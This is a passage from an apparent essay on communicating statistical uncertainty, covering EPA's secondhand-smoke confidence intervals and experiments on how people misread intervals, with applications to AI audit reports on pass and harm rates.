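Putting the ends of the 90% interval into the same formula gives 1.10 and 2.53, and the ends of the 95% interval give 1.03 and 2.84. Both calculations use 1.75 as an exact value, although most recent American studies had estimated it at between 1.55 and 2.0. When EPA varied the relative risk and the exposure adjustment separately, its estimate of annual deaths ranged from 400 to 7,000, though it considered those extremes unlikely.

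### Objections that a curve leaves open

The choice of studies mattered more than the confidence level. Schachtman Law's *EPA Cherry Picking (WOE)* (2012) reports that EPA's scientific advisers criticised the agency in 1991 for having no specific criteria for including studies, then dropped the objection the next year without explanation. A commentary published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that EPA left out two recent American studies and claims that including them would have made the result statistically insignificant even at the 90% level.

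The pooled estimate was fragile. A new study that found a relative risk of exactly 1 would have brought 1 into the 95% interval if it had about a fifth of the combined weight of the existing 11 studies, and into the 90% interval as well if it had about 70% of their weight. Adding the study would have moved the curve closer to 1 but also narrowed it, so a reader who saw only the old curve or only the new one could not have told how much the choice of studies mattered.

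EPA answered that the study its critics mentioned most often, by Brownson and colleagues, came out after its cut-off date for the literature. That study found no overall increase in risk, but found a significant increase among the women most exposed to their husbands' smoke. Another 1992 study, of women in Florida, found a 60% increase overall, so adding only the studies that weaken the result would also be cherry-picking.

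A small bias could also have changed the result. The statistician P. N. Lee had argued that smokers who claim never to have smoked could explain the entire excess risk, since smokers tend to marry smokers. EPA had already corrected for this bias and thought Lee overestimated it. But if the remaining bias had inflated the pooled relative risk by 1.5%, removing it would have lowered the bottom of the 95% interval to 1.

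EPA's conclusion didn't depend on the pooled interval. The agency considered the evidence from active smoking, the chemistry of secondhand smoke, and proof that nonsmokers absorb it sufficient to call it a known carcinogen. The risk also rose with exposure. Among the most heavily exposed American women, the relative risk was 1.38, with a 90% interval from 1.13 to 1.70, and even the 99% interval would just exclude 1. According to a reply to critics, also published by the Cato Institute, EPA pooled the studies to estimate the number of deaths and based the carcinogen finding on all the evidence.

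Huber, Brockie and Mahajan criticized EPA for taking that broader approach and relying on a "total weight of evidence" instead of any definitive set of data. That is a serious objection to how EPA judged causation, but it is hard to reconcile with the charge that everything depended on a 90% interval. EPA weakened its own case by claiming to be over 99.9% certain that secondhand smoke raises the risk. It based that figure on how consistent the studies were, but studies can also agree because they share a bias.

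In 1986, six years before EPA's report, the Surgeon General concluded that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer, and the National Academy of Sciences reached similar conclusions at about the same time (National Cancer Institute, 1999). Later evidence supported these conclusions, including Fontham's 1994 study, which found significantly higher risks from exposure at home, at work and in social settings. Health authorities now regard the link as established, and usually estimate that living with a smoker raises a nonsmoker's risk of lung cancer by 20% to 30%, close to EPA's figure of 19%.

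## An experiment on how the level changes what readers infer

Most people look at the range a report gives and form an impression of which values inside it are likely, even though anyone with a calculator can turn EPA's 90% interval into a 95% one. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013) tested whether that impression depends on the confidence level in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*.

Rinne and Mazzocco gave 200 psychology students rainfall figures for invented towns. For example, students read that Grand Prairie gets 30 inches of rain in an average year, with a 95% chance that any given year's total will be within 12 inches of that. This is a prediction interval, a range with a stated chance of containing a future observation. The students then estimated the chance that next year's total would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. To discourage calculation, they were asked for quick,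 intuitive answers in less than 15 to 20 seconds.

Each student did this for four towns, with intervals at 60%, 75%, 90% and 95%. All four intervals implied nearly the same normal curve, with a standard deviation of about 6 inches, so the right answers were always about 38%, 68% and 86%. The students didn't know that the curve was normal. Rinne and Mazzocco varied the order of the levels between students. They dropped six people whose answers were incomplete or incoherent, such as giving a narrow range a higher chance than a wider one, which left 194.

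### Working out the shape each reader had in mind

A student's three answers give a rough picture of the distribution the student imagined. If it is a normal curve with standard deviation σ, the chance of being within x inches of the average is 2Φ(x/σ) − 1, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z. As x grows, this chance rises quickly at first and then levels off. If the student imagines a flat distribution of width w, in which every total is equally likely, the chance is 2x/w, so doubling the range doubles the chance until it reaches 100%. Rinne and Mazzocco also tried a form of the t-distribution with a taller and sharper peak than the normal curve.

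For each student and each level, the researchers fitted all three shapes as closely as possible to the three answers, then recorded which fitted best. The pointed shape has two adjustable numbers and the others have one each, so they used a measure of fit that penalises the extra number.

| Level | Interval around the average | Normal fits best | Pointed fits best | Flat fits best | Average error in the chance of being within 6 inches |
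|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | ±5 inches | 79 | 83 | 32 | 1 point too low |
| 75% | ±7 inches | 78 | 68 | 48 | less than 1 point too low |
| 90% | ±10 inches | 54 | 55 | 85 | 6 points too low |
| 95% | ±12 inches | 38 | 62 | 94 | 10 points too low |

A flat distribution best fitted the answers of 94 of the 194 students after a 95% interval, but of only 32 after a 60% interval. After the 95% interval, students on average put the chance of being within 6 inches at 58% instead of 68%, so they thought rainfall was less predictable than it was. Even the 38 students whose answers looked normally distributed imagined too wide a curve, with an average standard deviation of 7.8 inches.

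After seeing the 95% interval, students gave answers for the 3-inch range that were only about 2 points too low on average, because larger errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Students who pictured a pointed curve were about 20 points too high, and those who pictured a flat one were about 15 points too low.

The students with flat distributions seem to have scaled the stated percentage in proportion to the range. Spreading 95% evenly over ±12 inches puts 24% within 3 inches, 48% within 6 and 71% within 9, all far too low. It also implies a flat distribution 25.3 inches wide, and the average width Rinne and Mazzocco found was 24.4. For the 90% interval, proportional scaling implies a width of 22.2 inches, exactly what they found.

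The same mistake causes smaller errors at the 60% level. Spreading 60% evenly over ±5 inches puts 36% within 3 inches and, at the same rate, 72% within 6. Both figures are close to the correct ones because a normal curve is fairly flat near its centre.

### Mathematical skill and the limits of the experiment

The students also took a ten-question maths test. Those with higher scores made somewhat smaller errors overall but were no less likely to imagine a flat distribution. After the 95% interval, a flat distribution fitted best for 35 of the 67 students in the top group (52%) and 13 of the 37 in the bottom group (35%). Rinne and Mazzocco suggest that scaling in proportion is a "mathematical" rule that numerate people use when they have no intuitive sense of the numbers. Having taken a statistics course made no detectable difference to students' errors, although the survey didn't ask what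 the course covered.

The counts in the table are rough. Each fit used only three answers, and all three shapes usually fitted well, so small differences often decided which one counted as best. The choice of questions may also have exaggerated the drop in flat distributions at 60%. Someone who scales a 60% interval in proportion gets an impossible 108% chance of being within 9 inches, so they have to give a lower answer, and their answers may then no longer fit a flat distribution. The average errors don't depend on the fitting, though, and they also grow at the higher levels.

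Students giving quick answers for course credit are also poor stand-ins for a regulator who has a week to read an audit. Some regulators would do the calculation or ask a statistician.

An audit usually gives a confidence interval, which is harder to interpret than a prediction interval. The 95% for rainfall is the chance that next year's total will be in the range, so the students' answers could be right or wrong. The 95% on a model's pass rate isn't a probability of that kind, but readers can make the same mistake. In the example of 700 passes in 1,000, a reader might treat every rate from 67.2% to 72.8% as equally plausible, although the result is more than six times as probable if the true rate is 70% as it is if the true rate is 67.2%.

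Rinne and Mazzocco conclude that 75% may be a better convention than 90% or 95% for many intervals meant to describe uncertainty. Their data support this for conveying the shape of a distribution, at least on average. But 75% would be a bad general rule for audits, because a 75% interval misses the true value a quarter of the time. For 700 passes in 1,000, it runs from 68.3% to 71.7%, which would favor the vendor with a contractual minimum of 67%. After the fight over EPA's 90% intervals, an agency that moved to 75% could also expect to be accused of lowering its standards.

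### Ranges without a shape

*At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies that asked people directly how they imagined the values in a numerical range were distributed, and their answers differed widely. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019), written for the European Food Safety Authority, reports that people given three options divided fairly evenly between saying all values were equally likely and saying the middle values were more likely, while between 8% and 12% said the extremes were more likely.

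More numerate people were more likely to choose the central shape, which seems to conflict with the results for rainfall. Recognising the right shape in a list may be easier than producing percentages that match it. The rainfall students with high maths scores also gave normal-looking answers at least as often as the others, and gave pointed ones less often.

*The Uniformity Fallacy* found a similar mistake with bar graphs of averages. Participants drew the data they thought lay behind the graph, and about one in three assumed that the data were spread roughly evenly over their whole range.

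The people who drew flat data saw only a bar, so the mistake may be less common when a graph shows the spread.

Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) found in *Lay understanding of probability distributions* that laypeople's intuitions about distributions "can be highly accurate" in other conditions. They controlled exactly what information each person saw, so that there was a right answer. People may therefore have trouble with a bare range more because it contains so little information than because they can't think about distributions.

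When a range doesn't show the shape of the distribution, people can also imagine one that suits their views. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) found in two studies that people's motivations and worldviews affected the distribution they imagined. For example, the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that people's interpretation of a range shifted toward their beliefs about global warming. The effect remained after Dieckmann and colleagues controlled for numeracy and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

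Explaining the correct shape weakened the effect. Hart and colleagues add that a graph of the distribution eliminated it in one instance, although some people still thought the extremes were more likely.

This could easily happen with AI safety, where many readers already trust or distrust the developer. In the earlier example of 4 harmful outputs in 1,000, the 95% interval for the harm rate is 0.11% to 1.02%. If the report gives only that range, a supporter can imagine the true rate is probably near 0.1%, and a critic can imagine it is probably near 1%. A neutral reader who correctly expects the most likely rate to be away from both ends would choose the midpoint, 0.56%, but the best estimate is 0.4%.

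Adding a best estimate helps, but some people still focus on the top of the range. The same review describes a study by Johnson and Slovic in which people read that a chemical in drinking water would most likely give cancer to 1 person in a million, but that the true figure could be from zero to 10 in a million. About half thought the highest number was correct. A clean red-team test gives a similar range, with a best estimate of zero and an upper bound such as 0.57%, so some readers will probably take the upper bound as the harm rate.

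### Wide intervals that look less certain

A higher confidence level makes an interval wider, and many people see a wide interval as a sign that the forecaster knows less. Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues studied this in six experiments, reported in *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain*.

In five of the experiments, 923 students and online workers compared forecasts from two invented teams of climate scientists. One team might predict warming of 1.1 to 6.4°C and the other 2.2 to 5.4°C. The wide range contains the narrow one, so it is at least as likely to be right. People mostly chose the narrow forecast when asked which conveyed more certainty, and only about 40% chose the wide one when asked which was more likely or more certain to be correct. Across all the questions in the four experiments that offered three answers, 45% of responses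 treated the narrow forecast as more certain and 26% the wide one.

This is partly reasonable, because a team with better models can often give a narrower forecast, and "certainty" can refer to how much the team knows. But that doesn't explain why most people failed to choose the wide range when asked about correctness.

In the sixth experiment, Løhre and colleagues explained both ways of thinking to 105 students in Oslo. The students found it slightly more natural to associate wide ranges with uncertainty, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale.

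A developer that reports a 99% interval could therefore seem less sure of its results than a rival that draws bars of one standard error, even if their data are equally good. This gives developers a reason to prefer short bars, especially if they don't have to label them.

However, the climate forecasts came without confidence levels. Løhre and colleagues cite a later experiment in which most people said that a wide interval with a 90% probability was more certain than a narrow one with a 50% probability. Labelling intervals with their confidence levels may therefore fix much of the problem.

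Width may also matter less when readers see only one interval. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which people read an estimate of British unemployment with a 95% range, a range half as wide (about 68%) or one twice as wide (99.99%). Each person saw only one version, and the width had no significant effect on how uncertain they thought the number was. The researchers suggest that people couldn't tell whether a range was wide or narrow without something to compare it with. If so, short bars help developers most on charts that compare several companies' models, and help little in a report on a single model.

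### Improving a report that gives one interval

If an audit gives only "67.2% to 72.8%", readers have to guess the interval's level and the shape of the distribution. Hart and colleagues recommend giving a central estimate and describing the distribution behind any range. The auditor could do this in one sentence, without a graph, by writing that the best estimate is 70%, that the interval is at the 95% level, and that values near 70% fit the data much better than values near either end.

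Another option, suggested by Løhre and colleagues, is to print a narrow interval and a wide one together. Seeing both also makes it hard for readers to imagine a flat distribution. If 95% of years are within 12 inches of the average, a flat distribution would put about 40% within 5 inches, so a reader who sees that the real figure is 60% has evidence of a peak in the middle. For the pass rate, the auditor could print the 50% interval, 69.0% to 71.0%, beside the 95% one. Løhre and colleagues warn that a second interval makes the message more complicated, and none of these experiments tested whether printing both would correct the mistake.

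A confidence or likelihood curve would show the peak directly, but none of these experiments used one. The graph that helped in Dieckmann and colleagues' work was a simple picture of a probability distribution. Right after seeing a hump in the middle, someone can say that the middle is more likely even if they can't read a probability from the graph.

The curves in an audit are also easier to misread than that picture. The confidence curve for 700 passes in 1,000 has a height of about 0.5 at 69%, and a reader could easily take this to mean a 50% chance that the true rate is 69%. A reader could also mistake the area under the likelihood curve for a probability. To test whether people avoid these mistakes, researchers would need to show them the full display and ask questions with known answers.

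## Experiments with researchers reading graded intervals

Statistical training doesn't reliably stop people from misreading intervals. Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, gave a short quiz to 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers in the Netherlands. In the quiz, a professor reports a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4 for an average, and the reader marks six statements about it as true or false. None of the six follows from the professor's result, but 59% of the researchers accepted the statement that there is a 95% probability that the true average lies between 0.1 and 0.4.

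On average, the researchers accepted 3.45 of the six statements. The first-year students, who hadn't yet taken a course on statistical inference, accepted 3.51. Only three researchers (3%) rejected all six. Researchers who rated themselves as more experienced in statistics did no better than the rest.

The quiz may make researchers look worse than they are, because it also counts as false the statement that "we can be 95% confident" the average lies in the range, which is how many textbooks put it. Miller and Ulrich suggested that people had understood the statements in their own, correct way. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) defended the original finding in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*. People who write such quizzes also disagree about the answers. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and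 colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students and professionals interpret statistics, and found several that had marked a dubious reading of an interval as correct. They still concluded that misreadings were common in every group, including people with long experience.

Reading the 95% as a probability often does little harm, because a credible interval can be almost identical. Looking only at whether the interval includes some critical value is usually worse.

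In *Confidence intervals permit, but do not guarantee, better inference than statistical significance* (2010), Coulson, Healey and colleagues emailed published authors in psychology, neuroscience and medicine about two invented trials of an insomnia treatment. One trial found an average advantage of 3.61, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 6.61. The other found 2.23, with an interval from −1.41 to 5.87. Only the second interval includes zero, but the trials agree well. The p-value for the difference between them is 0.55, and combining them gives an interval from 0.81 to 5.29, which is stronger evidence for the treatment than either trial alone.

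Of the 330 authors who replied, some had seen intervals and others had seen p-values. They used a seven-point scale to rate how consistent the trials were, and a good answer would be 6 or 7. The average rating was 4.49 with intervals and 4.05 with p-values. Medical authors did no better than the others, although medical journals had routinely printed intervals since the mid-1980s.

The emails with intervals didn't mention statistical significance, but 44% of the people who received them brought it up in their comments. Of those, 40% described the two trials as similar, compared with 95% of those who didn't mention it. Coulson and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the comments, so they ran a follow-up with 50 Australian psychologists, who all saw the intervals as a graph. The psychologists judged the trials similar in 2 of the 26 cases where they explained their rating in terms of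 significance, and in 48 of the 61 where they explained it in terms of the intervals. The difference is very large, but it is a correlation, and fewer than one in six of the people contacted replied to either survey.

The same mistake could easily happen with audits. In the earlier example, the 95% interval for 700 passes in 1,000 lies just above the contractual minimum of 67%. If a second auditor counts 690 passes in 1,000, the interval runs from 66.1% to 71.9%, and a journalist could accurately report that one audit confirmed the minimum and the other didn't. But the two results differ by less than the sampling error, and combining them gives an interval from 67.5% to 71.5%, whose lower limit is further above the minimum than the first audit's, while the second audit's is below it.

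### Measuring the cliff effect

Printing intervals instead of p-values can make the cliff effect, a sudden drop in confidence, more common. Lytsy and colleagues describe an experiment with 66 PhD students in which the effect occurred more often with intervals, contrary to what the experimenters expected.

In *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?*, Helske, Helske and colleagues (2020) tested whether better graphs would help. They used email and social media to recruit researchers who use statistics in their work, and analysed the answers of 113. Each participant read that a random sample of 50 or 200 Swedish adults had taken a new drug for a week. Participants then saw the average change in weight and moved a slider from "zero confidence" to "full confidence" to show how sure they were that the drug increased weight.

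Each participant judged eight results, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.8, in each of four displays. The text version gave the average, the 95% interval and the p-value. The plain interval was an ordinary error bar. The gradient plot was a solid block over the 95% interval that faded out towards the ends of the 99.9% interval. Correll and Gleicher had earlier tested this design on the general public. The violin plot had similar colouring, but was widest at the estimate and tapered towards both ends.

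Helske and colleagues measured the cliff effect as a participant's confidence when the p-value was 0.04 minus their confidence when it was 0.06. These two p-values represent nearly the same result. With 200 adults, they correspond to average weight gains of about 0.44 kg (95% interval 0.02 to 0.86) and 0.40 kg (95% interval −0.02 to 0.82). Someone who started with a flat prior would be 98% sure of a weight gain after the first result and 97% sure after the second.

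| Display | Average drop in the raw answers | Modelled drop | 95% credible interval for the modelled drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with p-value | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.18 to 0.28 |
| Plain 95% interval | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.25 to 0.34 |
| Gradient plot | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Violin | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.11 to 0.20 |

The figures are modelled for an average participant, and the model allows for a sudden change in confidence at a p-value of 0.05. With the plain interval, confidence fell by almost a third of the scale, about twice as much as with the gradient or violin plot. The drop was also larger with the plain interval than with the text, even though the text printed the p-value.

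Individual answers varied a lot. The median drop in the raw answers was 0.17 with the plain interval, 0.11 with text, 0.10 with the violin and 0.08 with the gradient plot. So the typical reader did about as well with text as with the graded displays, and the higher average drop with text came mostly from a minority whose confidence fell sharply.

Some participants made the opposite mistake and became more confident as the evidence got weaker. Six percent raised their confidence by more than 0.2 between p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 with the gradient plot, compared with 1% with the plain interval. Helske and colleagues suggest in their supplement that this could count as an "equally wrong interpretation", and note that it makes the average drop in confidence look smaller. When they removed the answers with clear reversals, the drop grew to 0.32 for the plain interval and about 0.17 for the graded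 displays, so reversals don't explain the difference between the displays.

The benefit also depended on the readers' field. Among specialists in visualisation and human-computer interaction, the gradient plot cut the modelled drop from 0.24 to 0.06. Among physical and life scientists, the drop fell only from 0.26 to 0.20, the same as with text. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers had the largest drops with every display, including 0.41 with the plain interval. Each group had only 21 to 34 people, so the exact figures are unreliable.

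Helske and colleagues shared the survey in an online group whose members had argued against yes-or-no readings of statistics, so the sample probably had unusually strong views on the subject. They expect the cliff effect to be larger among researchers in general.

### Comparing two groups

Checking a harm rate against a regulatory limit resembles the drug task, because readers compare one estimate with a fixed value. Charts of several AI models require readers to compare estimates with separate error bars. Helske and colleagues tested this second kind of comparison in a smaller experiment, with 37 usable participants. Participants saw separate intervals for the average weight loss in one group of 50 adults who took a drug and another who took a placebo. A stepped violin plot, with bands at the 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% and 99.9% levels, replaced the text.

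The cliff effect mostly disappeared. The average drop in the raw answers was 0.07 with plain intervals, 0.06 with the stepped violin, and 0.01 with both the gradient plot and the smooth violin. The model estimate of the drop for plain intervals was 0.10. People were also less confident overall than in the larger experiment. At a p-value of 0.04, their average confidence was about 0.5, compared with 0.7 in the larger one.

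Helske and colleagues suggest that the cliff effect may be more common when people compare an estimate with a constant, but they warn that the small sample or the setup could also be responsible. The setup seems a likely explanation. In the one-group task, the 95% interval starts to include zero exactly when the p-value passes 0.05. The two-group task has no such visible change at 0.05, because two 95% bars of equal length just touch at a p-value of about 0.006 and already overlap at 0.04. Readers who judge by overlap would therefore show a cliff near 0.006, but the model allowed for a break only at 0.05.

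This is a problem for charts that compare AI models, because an interval for the difference brings back the line at zero, and probably the cliff effect too. A graded interval for the difference might be a good compromise, but neither experiment tested graded intervals with two groups.

### What the graded displays cost

In a small pilot before the main experiment, participants tended to mistake the violin for an ordinary violin plot, which shows how individual data points are spread out. On that reading, a narrow violin would mean that everyone's weight changed by about the same amount, when it means that the researchers know the average precisely. Helske and colleagues added an explanation of how they had drawn the violin, and explained the other displays too to keep the comparison fair.

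The results therefore apply to graphs with instructions, read by people who already understood confidence intervals. Even so, 17 participants in the one-group experiment said the violin might require training, and 13 found its fading ends hard to see. Eleven thought the gradient plot could make it harder to draw conclusions. The plain interval got the most praise for clarity, from 42 people, although 33 thought it left out useful information.

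Participants also ranked the displays. In the one-group experiment, they liked the violin and the plain interval about equally, most often put text last, and disagreed widely about the gradient plot. In the two-group experiment, the stepped violin was the favourite, with an estimated 42% ranking it first. Confidence dropped nearly as much with it as with the plain intervals, mainly because a few people had very large drops. So an auditor who chose the display readers liked most wouldn't necessarily get the one with the smallest cliff effect.

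Some readers may dislike graded displays because they want a definite answer. In a 2024 update to *Bad Stats* (2014), a web page that campaigns for better statistical reporting, the visualisation researcher Pierre Dragicevic concedes that people find it hard not to read intervals as yes or no. He thinks showing continuous distributions might partly help, but expects many readers to be uncomfortable with them. Regulators have another reason to want a definite answer, because they eventually have to approve or reject a system. A cut-off set beforehand is reasonable for that decision, but it is still a poor guide to how strong the evidence is.

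### How close these displays come to a full curve

The gradient plot leaves out most of the confidence curve. Like the "smudge plot" Arawjo proposed for AI test results, it is solid across the 95% interval, so its shading varies only where the curve is below a height of 0.05.

The violin is much closer to a likelihood curve. Its outline is a t-distribution, the bell-shaped curve statisticians use for an average when they must estimate the spread from the data. If the data are normal, this has exactly the same shape as the profile likelihood for the average, so the violin is a likelihood curve turned on its side and mirrored. However, it has no scale, so a reader can't easily work out how much better the centre fits the data than the ends of the 95% interval. A confidence curve would have tapered further by those ends.

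The experiments also used only symmetrical results. A violin plot based on the bell curve wouldn't work for rare harms, where a full curve is most useful. For 4 harmful outputs in 1,000, it would extend to harm rates below zero. An auditor would have to draw the actual, lopsided likelihood curve instead, and neither experiment tested whether people can read one.

Helske and colleagues marked a 95% threshold on every display to make the displays comparable. A curve without a marked threshold might reduce the cliff effect further, but it might also annoy readers, since six people in the two-group experiment complained that the smooth violin didn't mark the interval clearly enough.

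### Smaller drops and correct readings

A smaller cliff effect doesn't mean that people understood the result. A participant who always left the slider in the middle would have no cliff effect. Blurring the edge of an interval also makes results on either side of it look more alike, so people may give similar answers just because they can't see the edge. Helske and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no thinking may differ from yes-or-no graph reading, and their experiments can't separate the two.

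More fundamentally, the question has no right answer. In the comments on a 2023 blog post, also titled *Can Visualization Alleviate Dichotomous Thinking?*, the visualisation researcher Jessica Hullman called the study rigorous but objected that it isn't clear what "confidence" on a slider means. Hullman proposed telling participants beforehand how plausible different effects were, showing them the sample, and asking whether they would bet on a positive effect. The experimenters could then calculate the best choice and compare participants' decisions with it. A co-author of the paper replied that a bet is itself a yes-or-no choice and would hide the gradual changes the study was meant to measure. Hullman disagreed, because participants can also give graded judgements in such a task.

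Another commenter noticed that average confidence was only about 0.05 when the p-value was 0.8. That is too low if participants were answering the question as written, because the estimated weight gain was still slightly above zero and someone with a flat prior would put the chance of a real gain at 60%. Participants may have been thinking about whether the gain was large enough to matter, as a third commenter suggested, or they may have mistaken weak evidence for evidence of no effect. The range of confidence was similar with all four displays, so the graded ones don't seem to have corrected this. If regulators read audits the same way, they could take a test too small to detect an increase in harmful outputs as evidence that there was none, even if the report used a gradient or violin plot.

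## Experiments with non-specialists reading whole distributions

No published experiment appears to have tested whether laypeople or regulators understand a confidence curve, a p-value function or a likelihood curve. Nor does anyone seem to have given readers the same AI test result in different formats. Infanger and Schmidt-Trucksäss's claim that the curves are easy to interpret is therefore untested on people without statistical training, some of whom will read AI audits.

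Researchers have tested displays similar to likelihood and confidence curves, such as probability curves, shaded intervals and pictures made of dots. Most of the studies below recruited members of the public, but Helske and colleagues recruited researchers.

### Cumulative and density curves

The two standard ways to draw a probability distribution are the density curve and the cumulative curve. A density curve is highest over the most likely values, and the area under it across any range is the chance that the quantity falls in that range. A cumulative curve rises from 0 to 1, and its height at any value is the chance that the quantity is no larger than that value.

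*Graphical communication of uncertain quantities to non-technical people* (Ibrekk and Morgan, 1987) compared nine displays, including both of these. The participants were well educated but had little or no technical background. They estimated the mean of an uncertain quantity, the chance that it exceeded some value, and the chance that it fell between two values.

Different displays were best for different questions. Cumulative curves on their own severely misled some people about the mean, probably because nothing on the curve marks it. If the distribution is symmetrical, the mean is where the curve crosses one half, but a reader has to know that, and it isn't true of lopsided distributions. In the earlier test with 4 harmful outputs in 1,000, if the analyst's prior treats all harm rates as equally plausible, the density curve peaks at 0.40%, the cumulative curve crosses one half at 0.47%,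 and the mean is 0.50%.

Participants with a "rusty" knowledge of statistics did no better than the others, and even those with a good basic knowledge did worse than the researchers had hoped. Pending further experiments, Ibrekk and Morgan recommended printing a cumulative curve directly above a density curve, on the same horizontal scale, with the mean marked on both.

A confidence curve is a cumulative curve folded in half. For the model with 700 passes in 1,000, the cumulative curve's height at a pass rate of 69% is about 0.245, so the confidence curve's height there is double that, 0.49. Above the estimate, you double the distance between the cumulative curve and 1 instead. Folding puts a sharp peak at the best estimate, so readers should find it much more easily. But the heights are still tail areas, which readers have to interpret differently from the height of a density curve.

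Cumulative curves help some readers answer other questions. Marcus (2014), in *Visual communication of uncertainty in continuous distributions*, a Fordham University dissertation, tested people who were knowledgeable but not necessarily technical. In the first of three studies, highly numerate participants answered more questions correctly with a cumulative curve or a quantile plot (which shows the values that given percentages of outcomes fall below) than with a box plot or a density curve. Less numerate participants did not show this advantage.

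Marcus also asked participants what range they expected a future forecaster to give, as a rough check on how much uncertainty they had taken in. They gave the widest ranges after a box plot and the narrowest after a density curve. So the familiar density curve may leave readers too sure of the answer, even though it looks easier to read than a cumulative curve.

In the second study, adding a cumulative curve to another plot raised the number of correct answers, and letting people switch between plots widened their ranges. Again, only highly numerate people benefited. An interactive audit page with a button for the full curve might therefore help an agency's statisticians but not most other visitors.

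*Graphical uncertainty representations for ensemble predictions* used seven kinds of graph to show forecasts of a child's growth, and asked people to compare the child's predicted length at age two with the rest of the population. Numeracy mattered here too, with more numerate people making smaller errors on average. How people read a graph also depended on its appearance and on what they had to estimate.

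### Bars, boxes, gradients and violins

Correll and Gleicher (2014) tested gradient and violin plots in *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, and Helske and colleagues later adapted the tests for researchers. Correll and Gleicher recruited 240 people in North America through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. About 96% had at least some college education.

Each person saw 36 graphs of one type, presented as election polls, snowfall forecasts or predicted payouts from investment funds. The ordinary graph was a bar with a 95% error bar. The box plot was unusual because its box showed the 50% interval and its whiskers showed the 95% interval. The gradient plot had the design described earlier, and the violin plot's width followed the density curve.

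In one experiment, 96 people saw a red dot marking a possible result, such as 55% of the vote. They predicted whether the real result would be higher or lower than the dot, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The expected answer was the side of the dot the estimate was on. In a second experiment, 96 people compared two estimates, predicted which would turn out higher, and rated how one-sided the result would be, from 0 to 3.

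| Display | Expected answer, one estimate | Confidence, one estimate | Predicted one-sidedness, two estimates | Confidence, two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar with error bar | 83.2% | 4.86 | 1.65 | 5.21 |
| Box plot | 87.4% | 4.86 | 1.54 | 5.02 |
| Gradient plot | 88.5% | 5.12 | 1.54 | 5.07 |
| Violin plot | 89.2% | 5.06 | 1.43 | 5.02 |

With two estimates, people who saw bars expected a more one-sided result and were more confident about it, even when the difference between the estimates wasn't statistically significant. The effects are small, at most about a quarter of a point on either scale. Correll and Gleicher acknowledge that it's hard to tell how much these effects matter in practice, and they couldn't say whether the gradient plot or the violin plot was better.

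The box plot deserves more attention than Correll and Gleicher gave it. It shows a narrow interval and a wide one together, as Løhre and colleagues suggested, and it did about as well as the gradient plot on every measure except confidence in the first experiment. Correll and Gleicher considered box plots unsuitable because people normally use them to show how data are spread out. An auditor could avoid that problem by drawing a thick line for the 50% interval and a thin one for the 95% interval, though they didn't test that version.

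When shown bars, people also thought a red dot below the top of the bar, and so inside it, was more likely than one the same distance above the top. The other displays did not cause this bias. AI developers often draw scores as bars, and a bar for a harm rate starts at zero, so the bias would make rates below the estimate look more likely than rates above it.

In an experiment with 48 people, 91.6% of answers were as expected when the chart showed the margin of error as an error bar, but only 62.2% were when the margin appeared only in a note under the chart. People given only the note were also more confident, at 5.4 against 4.9. A "±" figure in a footnote is therefore a poor substitute for an interval on the chart.

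When people compared two estimates, their average confidence rose gradually as the p-value fell, with no obvious cliff effect at 0.05. Laypeople who have never heard of the 0.05 convention may have no reason to treat it as a boundary, so a curve might do less to correct their thinking than it does for researchers. But averages can hide sudden changes in individual answers, and the two-group displays had no line at zero.

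Of these experiments, a pilot by Correll and Gleicher came closest to testing a confidence curve. It used a violin plot whose width at each value was the chance of a result at least that far from the mean. That chance is the two-sided p-value, so the outline was a confidence curve and its mirror image. The general audience found this version more confusing than the density version, and the researchers dropped it. They give no figures for the pilot, so it is only weak evidence that the public would find a likelihood curve easier to read than a confidence curve.

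In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) tested eight displays on Mechanical Turk. They warn that when a design emphasises the means, people may overlook the uncertainty and judge the size of an effect by the distance between the means on the page. Two confidence curves on one chart could easily encourage this, because each would have a sharp point at its estimate.

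### Certainty about an average

A confidence curve can be narrow even when individual results vary widely. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) tested whether laypeople distinguish uncertainty in an estimate from variation in individual results.

Participants were asked to imagine sliding a boulder across ice against an equally skilled opponent, with 250 "Ice Dollars" for whoever slid theirs further. They could rent a special boulder that went 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. The standard deviation was 15.3 metres for both boulders, so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time.

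Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals for the two averages, based on 1,000 slides of each boulder. The standard error was 15.3 / √1,000 ≈ 0.48 metres, so the intervals extended about 0.95 metres each way. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which covered most individual slides and ran from about 70 to 130 metres for the standard boulder.

The analysis covered 1,743 people, after excluding those who failed an attention check. On average, people who saw confidence intervals thought the special boulder would win 86% of the time, while people who saw prediction intervals said 67%. Both estimates were too high, but the second was much closer. The first group would pay 80 Ice Dollars to rent the boulder and the second 50. It was worth 17.5 to someone maximising their expected winnings, because it raised the chance of a 250-dollar prize by seven percentage points.

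Describing both kinds of interval in the caption narrowed the gap in what people would pay from 30 Ice Dollars to 18. It also narrowed, but didn't close, the gap in their estimates of the chance of winning.

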